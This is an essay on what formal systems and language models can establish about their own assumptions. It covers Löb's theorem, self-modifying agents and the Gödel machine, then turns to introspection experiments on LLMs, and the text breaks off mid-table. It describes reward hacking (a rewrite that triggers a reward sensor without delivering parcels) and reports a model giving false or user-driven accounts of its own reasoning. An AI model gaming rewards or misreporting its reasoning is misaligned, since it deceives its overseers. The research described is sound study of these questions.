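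An experiment could test whether each toss is the opposite of the last or the toss number decides the result. Suppose toss 21 lands heads, so both rules predict tails for toss 22. Instead of tossing the coin, someone places it on the table heads up. Toss 23 should then be tails under the first rule and heads under the second. A learner that only watches the coin has to wait for this to happen by accident. The coin may also be fair, with a faulty camera reporting heads and tails in turn however the coin lands. The learner receives only the camera's reports, so someone else would have to look at the coin to find out.

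## Proof and frameworks: what a system can establish about its own starting points

The coin learner could not find out which of its two rules was right by watching more tosses. A system that can reason can also study its own assumptions and try to prove that they are sound. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to do this for mathematics by showing, through elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, that its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 limit such proofs, and they led to a popular belief that no system can judge its own starting points.

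### Gödel's second theorem

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Let □*A* mean "some number is the code of a proof of *A*". A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The formula ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not", therefore expresses the theory's consistency in its own language.

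The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory *T* cannot prove this formula if two conditions hold. A computer must be able to decide which formulas are axioms, and *T* must contain enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* divides the second condition into three parts:

1. If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*.
2. *T* proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
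3. *T* proves that if □*A*, then □□*A*.

The proof uses a sentence *G* that *T* can show to be equivalent to ¬□*G*. Gödel's first theorem includes a short argument that a consistent *T* does not prove *G*, and *T* can carry out this argument itself. If *T* could also prove its own consistency, it could conclude ¬□*G*, and therefore *G*. Since a consistent *T* does not prove *G*, *T* would be inconsistent.

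The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists theories to which the theorems don't apply, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. It also explains that whether a theory can prove its own consistency depends on how we express consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a formula as provable only if it has a proof and no smaller number is the code of a proof of its negation. In a consistent theory, this definition makes exactly the same formulas provable as the ordinary one. Yet the theory can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code number *k*, so it only has to rule out proofs of 0 = 1 with codes up to *k*.

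A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The original axioms can't refute the new one, so the enlarged theory is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

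The claim that a theory's proofs are reliable can be split into one claim for each statement *A*: □*A* → *A* ("if *A* has a proof, then *A*"). In 1955 Martin Löb showed that, under the same conditions, a theory can prove this claim only for statements it can already prove.

Suppose *T* proves □*A* → *A*. Gödel's method gives a sentence *S* that *T* can show to be equivalent to □*S* → *A*. *T* can then reason as follows:

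1. If *S* has a proof, so does □*S* → *A*, because the two are equivalent.
2. If *S* has a proof, so does □*S*.
3. Combining these, if *S* has a proof, so does *A*.
4. By assumption, if *A* has a proof, then *A*. So □*S* → *A*.
5. This is equivalent to *S*, so *S* now has a proof.
6. From □*S* and step 4, *A* follows.

The argument works for any *A*. If *A* is 0 = 1, then □*A* → *A* amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem.

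### Trusting a successor's proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) why this matters for a system that builds a better version of itself. They wanted agents that would approve successors similar to themselves, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose a program controls a dam and takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms *T* that the action is safe. It evaluates whether to hand control to a faster program with the same axioms and rule.

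1. Before handing over, the old program has to prove that everything its successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check each action in advance, because the successor is supposed to find actions that the old program would not have found.
3. It can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* contains a proof that *b* is safe.
4. To conclude that *b* is safe, it needs □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe, for every possible *b*.
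5. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If *T* proved it for every action, *T* would also prove that closing all the gates during a flood is safe.

The old program can accept the conclusion of a proof it has found itself, because it can follow the steps. It has difficulty only with proofs it hasn't seen. The successor could submit each proof for checking before acting, but then the successor could act no faster than the old program can check.

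Another remedy is to give the old program a stronger theory, which includes the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. The old program can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker theory, so the theory weakens with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

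The obstacle may matter less for systems that do not require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggested another way to simplify the problem, by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the levels below it become more powerful.

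### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial program deals with the outside world, perhaps by ordinary trial-and-error learning. The other part searches for new code together with a proof that running it now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may replace even the proof searcher.

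If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. This is why Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal. The changes are optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, which describe its hardware, its initial program, its rewards and what its designers know about the environment.

One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits, which only outside input can change, are both 1. Suppose the designers meant this signal to show that a robot had delivered a parcel. A rewrite that makes the robot deliver more parcels could pass the test, but so could one that makes it trigger the sensor without delivering one. The axioms refer to bits, not parcels, so no proof from them can show that the second rewrite is worse.

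The axioms about the environment can fail in a similar way. They may state that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions. If the real distribution is not in the set, the machine can reason perfectly and still reach false conclusions, as the coin learner did. The axioms are stored in the machine's code, so a rewrite may replace them too, but only if the old axioms imply that the replacement is useful. The machine can therefore change its starting points, but it can judge them only by the axioms it already has.

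Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. This doesn't worry him, since he thinks humans "cannot do much either" without such a proof. That seems too pessimistic, because engineers often adopt a change after it works in tests. For example, Liu and his co-authors added noise to their orbit data without a proof that it would help. Löb's theorem also causes difficulty when the machine considers a new proof searcher, because this successor will make its own rewrites using proofs the machine has not seen.

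### Logical induction

A system can have some confidence in its future reasoning without proving that reasoning sound. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs.

The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A *logical inductor* sets its prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose each ticket is a bet that a particular digit of π, too far along to compute yet, is a seven. About one digit in ten is a seven, so if the price stayed at 0.3, a trader could keep making money by selling tickets. The price therefore has to approach 0.1, assuming there is no pattern that a fast program could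 exploit.

The same pressure produces a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today, conditional on giving it a probability above 0.9 next year. A trader could buy under that condition and sell at a profit next year. To prevent this kind of trade from working indefinitely, the conditional probability must eventually be about 0.9 or higher. The inductor thus comes to treat its later probabilities as reliable, without proving that any of the statements are true.

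A logical inductor also learns to expect that its axioms will not produce a contradiction in any proof below a certain length, even if that length grows very quickly. It never becomes certain of the full consistency statement, whose probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. Putnam's diagonal argument has a counterpart here, a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below one half today. The probabilities of such sentences settle near one half.

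These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The inductor also starts from a fixed set of axioms and treats their consequences as true when it pays out on tickets. If an axiom about the outside world is false, the inductor will still become more confident in what follows from it. It can learn how far to trust its reasoning from the axioms without learning whether they suit the world.

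### What incompleteness leaves open

Even when a formal system meets all of Gödel's conditions, its inability to prove its own consistency does not imply that it cannot evaluate its own frame. The popular argument that no AI system can evaluate its own frame, because AI systems are formal systems and formal systems cannot prove their own consistency, therefore fails.

Consistency is only a small part of what we want to know about a frame. The three-bit learner's assumptions may have been consistent, but it failed because its input left out the fourth bit. A proof of consistency would not have revealed this omission, and the learner could count its errors without such a proof.

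Theories can also prove a good deal about themselves. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because induction needs a separate one for each property. For each finite set of these axioms, Peano arithmetic can prove that the set is consistent. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so for each proof, the theory can show that the proof doesn't end in a contradiction. But it can't combine these infinitely many results to prove the general statement that no proof ends in a contradiction.

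The logician Sergei Artemov thinks the separate results are enough. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he constructs what he calls a *selector proof*, which combines a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that the derivation is free of contradictions with a proof that the procedure always works. Both fit within Peano arithmetic. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI.

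Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Gödel's formula expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. The axioms of Peano arithmetic allow models with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an extra number satisfies the formula for being a proof of 0 = 1, although it does not represent any actual proof. Artemov therefore regards Gödel's formula as stronger than the claim that no actual proof derives 0 = 1.

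The crucial step is from "for every proof, Peano arithmetic proves that it does not end in a contradiction" to "no proof ends in a contradiction". This step assumes that what Peano arithmetic proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents the theory from proving that kind of assumption in general. Artemov answers that his argument is an ordinary mathematical proof, and that writing it in Peano arithmetic only shows that it needs no outside assumptions. That is a fair reply to someone who already accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts them. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) finds a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but also shows that Peano arithmetic has selector proofs of the consistency of infinitely many theories stronger than itself.

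A system can also examine one theory from within another. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond the whole numbers. His proof otherwise needs only very simple induction, so the theory it uses and Peano arithmetic do not contain each other. A computer can use both. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may also doubt Gentzen's principle, but it is at least a different assumption, and so more useful than trying to prove Peano arithmetic consistent from its own axioms.

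The argument is even weaker for a neural network, which is not a proof system. A language model can write that Peano arithmetic is consistent without having proved it, and it will probably be right. But it can write false statements just as easily, so this ability does not make it superior to a proof system.

People sometimes use Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds must surpass any machine. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that humans can see the truth of a sentence that a given machine cannot prove. There is wide agreement that this argument fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem guarantees the sentence's truth only if the machine's theory is consistent, and humans can't always tell whether a theory is consistent, so they have no general exemption from Gödel's limits.

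### A question that an accurate system cannot answer

Gödel's method supports a narrower claim. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system may reply "don't know" instead of answering a question, and it is *accurate* if the answers it does give are never wrong. It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a proof.

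Their simplest construction is a program *D* built around a given system *A*:

1. Ask *A* whether *D* will stop within a million steps.
2. If *A* answers "no", stop.
3. Otherwise, run forever.

If *A* quickly answers "no", *D* stops soon afterwards, and if *A* answers "yes", *D* runs forever, so both answers are wrong. An accurate *A* must therefore reply "don't know" or use up nearly all of the million steps. But anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can work out the answer in a few lines. *D* could stop in time only after a false "no", which *A* never gives, so *D* does not stop in time.

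A related program with no time limit leads to the same result for the question of whether a program stops on every input. The problem remains when some error is allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system must abstain on it.

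The system fails because the correct answer depends on what it answers, not because it has a blind spot, since it receives the full text of the program. It can work out that *D* will not stop in time *if* the system is accurate, but it can't give that conclusion as its answer without the condition. The humans can reach the conclusion by assuming that the system is accurate, so their proof is only as reliable as that assumption. Someone could make a human fail in a similar way by writing a program that waits for that person's prediction and then does the opposite.

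Retraining doesn't remove the limit. A retrained system could answer the question about *D*, which refers to the old version, but someone could write a new program that refers to the retrained one. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result describes the worst case, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Most questions about a frame don't have this self-defeating form. For example, the model's answer doesn't affect whether a tokenizer makes addition harder.

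### Carnap on choosing a framework

Rudolf Carnap gave a different reason not to expect a proof that a framework is correct. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he distinguished questions we ask within a framework from questions about the framework itself. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is an *internal* question, which we can answer using the rules of arithmetic (101 is one). "Do numbers really exist?" is an *external* question when a philosopher asks it to decide whether to accept talk of numbers at all. Carnap thought that this external question had no true or false answer, and that the only sensible version was the practical question of whether it is useful to talk in terms of numbers.

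On this view, there is a fact about which way of splitting a number into tokens, 8 302 080 or 830 208 0, leads to more accurate addition, but no fact about which is correct. Singh and Strouse measured the difference in accuracy. Carnap accepted that questions about efficiency are factual, so a system can investigate how well a frame serves a purpose, provided that it has a purpose to judge the frame by.

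That purpose may itself come from the frame. In the orbit experiments, the short window led the network to represent forces more accurately, but the training loss gave no reason to prefer it.

### Rebuilding the boat at sea

W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw Carnap's line. He argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we can revise almost any of them, including basic principles, if we make enough changes elsewhere. Astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by adding a planet, Neptune, while Einstein explained Mercury's with a new theory of gravity. For Quine, changing a framework differs only in degree from changing an ordinary belief.

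He often used an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. In the same way, we can judge a frame from within by questioning any of its beliefs, but not all of them at once, because we have no position outside all our beliefs from which to compare them with the world.

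Some AI systems cannot change parts of their own starting frame. A language model in use cannot change its tokenizer, and a Bayesian learner cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, though the whole development process can change both. A Gödel machine can in principle replace every part of its frame, but each time it must use its current frame to prove that the change is an improvement. This is a stricter requirement than the one facing Quine's sailors, who rebuild their ship at sea and need only good reason to think that a new plank will hold.

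Replacing one plank at a time can also miss improvements that need several changes at once, such as combining continuous coordinates with noise in the orbit experiments. Quine did not require changes to be this small, but his image does not show how to decide which planks to replace together.

### Davidson on conceptual schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that different people's frameworks might organise experience so differently that nobody could compare the results. He took such a framework, or conceptual scheme, to be something a language expresses, so a completely different scheme would require a language we could not translate.

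A language that we could not translate at all would count as an alternative scheme only if it were largely true. Davidson argued that we have no grasp of truth independent of translation. We explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying, in a language we understand, that snow is white. If we could not do this for any of a language's sentences, we would have no basis for calling them true.

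If translation fails only in places, we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat. Your companion may be wrong about the boat, or may use the word differently. To decide which, you have to assume that you agree about most other things. Davidson concluded that we can make sense of disagreements only against a shared background. He thought the notion of a conceptual scheme had no clear meaning, so he did not conclude that everyone has the same one.

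Davidson thought it makes no sense to ask whether our beliefs as a whole organise reality correctly. We can only find particular mistakes, using other beliefs that we keep. Quine's view is similar, but he still spoke of a conceptual scheme that we gradually improve, and Davidson rejected that way of speaking.

Davidson's argument does not rule out representational frames, because they are not rival languages. An engineer can describe two tokenizers in plain English and list the strings they split differently. Likewise, we compared two observers on the same four coloured cards. Davidson's point about a shared background helps explain why such comparisons work, because whoever makes them needs terms for both sides of the distinction that one observer misses.

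It is less clear whether anything could lie beyond *all* of our terms. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could not understand some of what adults know, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing more to understand. Nagel thought other beings might likewise understand things that adults cannot. If he is right, a frame could leave out something its owner could never describe, even after another observer tried to explain it.

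## Introspection experiments: what language models can report about themselves

A system may also describe itself wrongly when the facts are easy to put into words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it said that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Its internal computation was different. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit was 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

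To find this out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce Claude's internal computations using features that people can interpret, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6. They traced which features contributed to the answer, then suppressed some of them in Claude to check that its output changed as expected. The method is incomplete, so it could have missed a computation that resembles carrying. But if the researchers are right about the pathways, Claude's explanation was wrong. Claude probably learned to add and to explain addition separately, since the explanations in its training text describe how people do it.

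Written reasoning can be just as misleading. In another of the team's examples, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do without a calculator, and a user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote out steps in which the cosine came to 0.8, a number the researchers traced back to the user's 4. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's steps changed to match.

### What an introspective report requires

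A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training, without inspecting its own architecture. For a report to count as introspective, Lindsey requires that the state it describes affect the report, so that a different state would produce a different report. This influence must also occur inside the network, which excludes a model that notices something odd by rereading its own output, since it is using only information available to any other reader.

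Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

- *Privileged access*: the report depends on something about the model's internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- *Second-order computation*: the report comes from an internal representation that is about another internal representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

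They illustrate the gap between these conditions with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing its input, are unusually large. The rule could detect interference reliably, and its report would depend on the internal state. But it would respond only to the size of the activations, without representing what had happened to the network.

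Such an alarm could help a system judge its frame, so privileged access is the more important condition here. The second condition still matters in practice, because an alarm that reacts only to the size of the activations will miss interference that leaves their size normal, and will go off when they are large for some harmless reason.

### Predicting one's own answers

One way to test for privileged access is to check whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model did better at this than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour.

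Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could succeed by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the property it was asked about. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, because an outsider can't run the same computation. They don't accept it as second-order computation, because the model would be answering the hypothetical question without examining how it answers questions.

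Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation after testing models on their knowledge of language. Models are generally better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. An identical twin might similarly predict someone's choices well without any access to their thoughts. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found no further advantage for self-prediction after accounting for this similarity. They later proposed a stricter test, in which a model's self-report has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

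Song's objection also applies to Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare models without fine-tuning them for self-prediction. The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Say which word will come at a given place, from first to tenth, in its own reply | 38–60% |
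| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which option it would choose after written reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of five similar questions led to its reply | 36–61% |
| Clues | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word | 91–99% |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This is moderate evidence of an advantage, but the comparison did not control for how similar the other models were to the one they predicted. The tasks also differ in how much they reveal about introspection. In the clue task, for example, good clues usually work for any competent guesser, and nearly every model scored highly.

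Naphade and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 chose each option in ethical dilemmas after written reasoning. They then asked it either to answer immediately or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a different explanation. When that model made a prediction, attention in one of its late layers was spread more widely over the text of the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into a run where the model answered immediately produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suspect that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may simply trigger that analysis, which would bring the model's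 answer closer to the one it gives after reasoning, without requiring any self-knowledge.

### Reporting preferences acquired in training

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested models' self-reports against preferences that the researchers had put into the models. They invented 100 people, each choosing between items of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, with five measurable attributes. For each person, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. A person with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −30 for size would prefer small flats with high ceilings.

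They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices on behalf of the same people. In separate conversations, they reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
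| Target weights and the weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The model's reports and the weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Common sense can't explain the accurate reports, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they made those choices in different conversations. Training on accurate reports also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

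Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They add that an outsider who watched many of the model's choices could also estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models a fact about themselves, such as "I prefer high ceilings", along with the preference. The models could then recall this fact without monitoring how they make each choice.

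Naphade and colleagues found a simple case of training that affects both behaviour and self-reports. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model also became better at answering questions about what its first word was likely to be, although its training had included no such questions.

### Injecting a concept

To test whether a model can report what is happening inside it at a given moment, Lindsey changed the activations directly. The procedure, which he calls *concept injection*, has four steps:

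1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector that represents dust.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the vector to the activations in one layer as the model reads the question and answers it.

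A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word. The last requirement excludes cases where the model inferred the injection from its own output. In one such case, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 concepts. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not just pushing it towards agreement. Success also depended on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised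 the injection.

In a second experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread" if he had injected the vector for "bread" while it was reading the original sentence. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting the one for "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect.

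The model's judgement of the answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier activations, which no reader of the conversation could see. But its output then included a made-up reason why bread had come to mind, so a report can depend on an internal state and still explain that state falsely.

Training after the initial text prediction greatly affected these abilities. Several versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests often reported injections that had not happened. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, did no better than chance overall. Other self-reports can also vary with the question. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models what they would choose to write for their own enjoyment, and later asked them to describe their experience of writing it. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations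 but denied having experiences in 85%.

DeTure, an independent researcher, argues that developers train models to misrepresent themselves. The study did not compare the answers with the models' internal states, so it cannot show which answers are false. A model could also have preferences without having experiences, so these two figures do not necessarily conflict.

### Detecting an anomaly or reporting a state

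Success in Lindsey's main experiment requires both detecting an injection and identifying its content. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) separated the two and concluded that models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess common words.

Some of Lindsey's results fit this account. When he injected random vectors, which have no known meaning, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern. But in the roughly 20% of trials that he counted as successes, the model named the right concept. This may not require much self-knowledge, because a concept's vector makes the model more likely to say the word for that concept. A general alarm could cause the model to report an injection, and the vector could then lead it to name the concept.

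Singh and colleagues tested whether models report an injected thought only when their activations have been changed. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt. They used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. The table shows how often three of these models claimed that a researcher had injected a thought when the only other choice was that nothing had happened.

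| Model | No intervention | Concept injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma never raised a false alarm on ordinary trials, so it would have looked introspective in the original design. But it reported injections far more often after manipulated prompts than after real injections. The larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-32B also detected some injections with few false alarms, but mistook manipulated prompts for injections too. Qwen2.5 rarely reported anything.

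If a model can only report an injection or say that nothing happened, it is understandable that it calls a manipulated prompt an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option, but the models still could not reliably tell the two apart. With one version of the instructions, the larger Llama model attributed real injections to an injection 40% of the time and to the prompt 38% of the time. When the prompt had been manipulated, it reported an injection 17% of the time and prompt manipulation 28% of the time, and otherwise said that nothing had happened.

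When the model reported any interference, it blamed an injection in about 52% of cases after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. This small difference is weak evidence that the model could tell the two causes apart, because results varied widely between concepts.

The result may not carry over to Lindsey's experiment, because the injections were at different layers. In the larger Llama model, Singh and colleagues got the best detection by injecting at layer 2 of about 80, whereas Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude. Activations near the input mostly record which tokens are in the prompt, so an early injection may resemble a change to the prompt. The models may also have misunderstood the task. They could have identified the manipulated prompts by reading them, without introspection.

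Singh and colleagues do not conclude that these models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of interference. They cite a study in which a fine-tuned Qwen model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. They think researchers will have to study the mechanism itself to show second-order computation, and they cite a 2026 paper by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others as a first step.

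### Labels that the input already gives away

Other experiments test whether models can report on their activations without any injection. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had a model read short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations. In a new conversation, they gave the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label others. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

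Singh and colleagues point out that the groups largely matched whether the behaviour was wrong, which the model could judge from the text. When they used the activations to form groups that did not follow this distinction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, the groups came from the main direction in which the activations varied. A simple classifier that received only the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

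Singh and colleagues applied the same control to a 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. In some examples, the prompt contains the false claim that the capital of France is Rome, while the model has learned that it is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly each belief appeared in the activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a false claim.

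| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier that saw only the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, true belief | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3, false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3, true belief | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, false claim | 42% | 50% |

The control showed that the names contain enough information to predict the levels this well. The classifier had an advantage, since it learned from 450 examples and the language models had only 30, but the control only needed to show that the information was there. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common each name is. The language models' accurate predictions therefore don't show that they consulted their own beliefs, although they might have.

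### How much a model can put into words

A model can report an internal state only if that state can affect its words in the right way. Earlier experiments on letter counting found that models could have the correct count in their middle layers and still give a wrong answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activations that is available for verbal report.

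Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects what the model says then or later. Let *h* be the activations at one position in that layer, and *h*′ the activations in the final layer at the same or a later position. The lens averages the effect of *h* on *h*′ over many positions and 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*.

Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives every token a score. A high score means that the activations generally make the model more likely to say that token at some point, even if it doesn't in this text. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" scored highly in its middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

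Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that combine a small number of these word directions the *J-space*. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought.

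If the features that add 36 and 59 also lie outside this space, that might explain why Claude could use them but not describe them. Somebody would have to check this, because the two experiments used different models.

The lens gives only a rough estimate of what a model can report. In its basic form it has one direction for each token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. A state outside the J-space may therefore still be reportable in a longer phrase. The list of tokens is part of the representational frame, and the lens would be especially likely to miss a concept that people have no word for.

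The words a model is ready to produce also seem to affect how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and suppressing the new word directions removed most of the improvement. Training a model to give better self-reports may therefore change the states it reports on.

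### Forecasting failures that come from the frame

These experiments test a model's knowledge of its current state or of its stable, learned tendencies to answer or choose in a certain way. They do not test its knowledge of the frame, such as which errors come from the input encoding or the training objective.

| Experiment | What the model reports on | Kind of knowledge tested |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an addition | How it computed an answer | Current state |
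| Concept injection | A change to its activations | Current state |
| Labels from activations | How it represents a description or belief | Current state, if the input does not give the label away |
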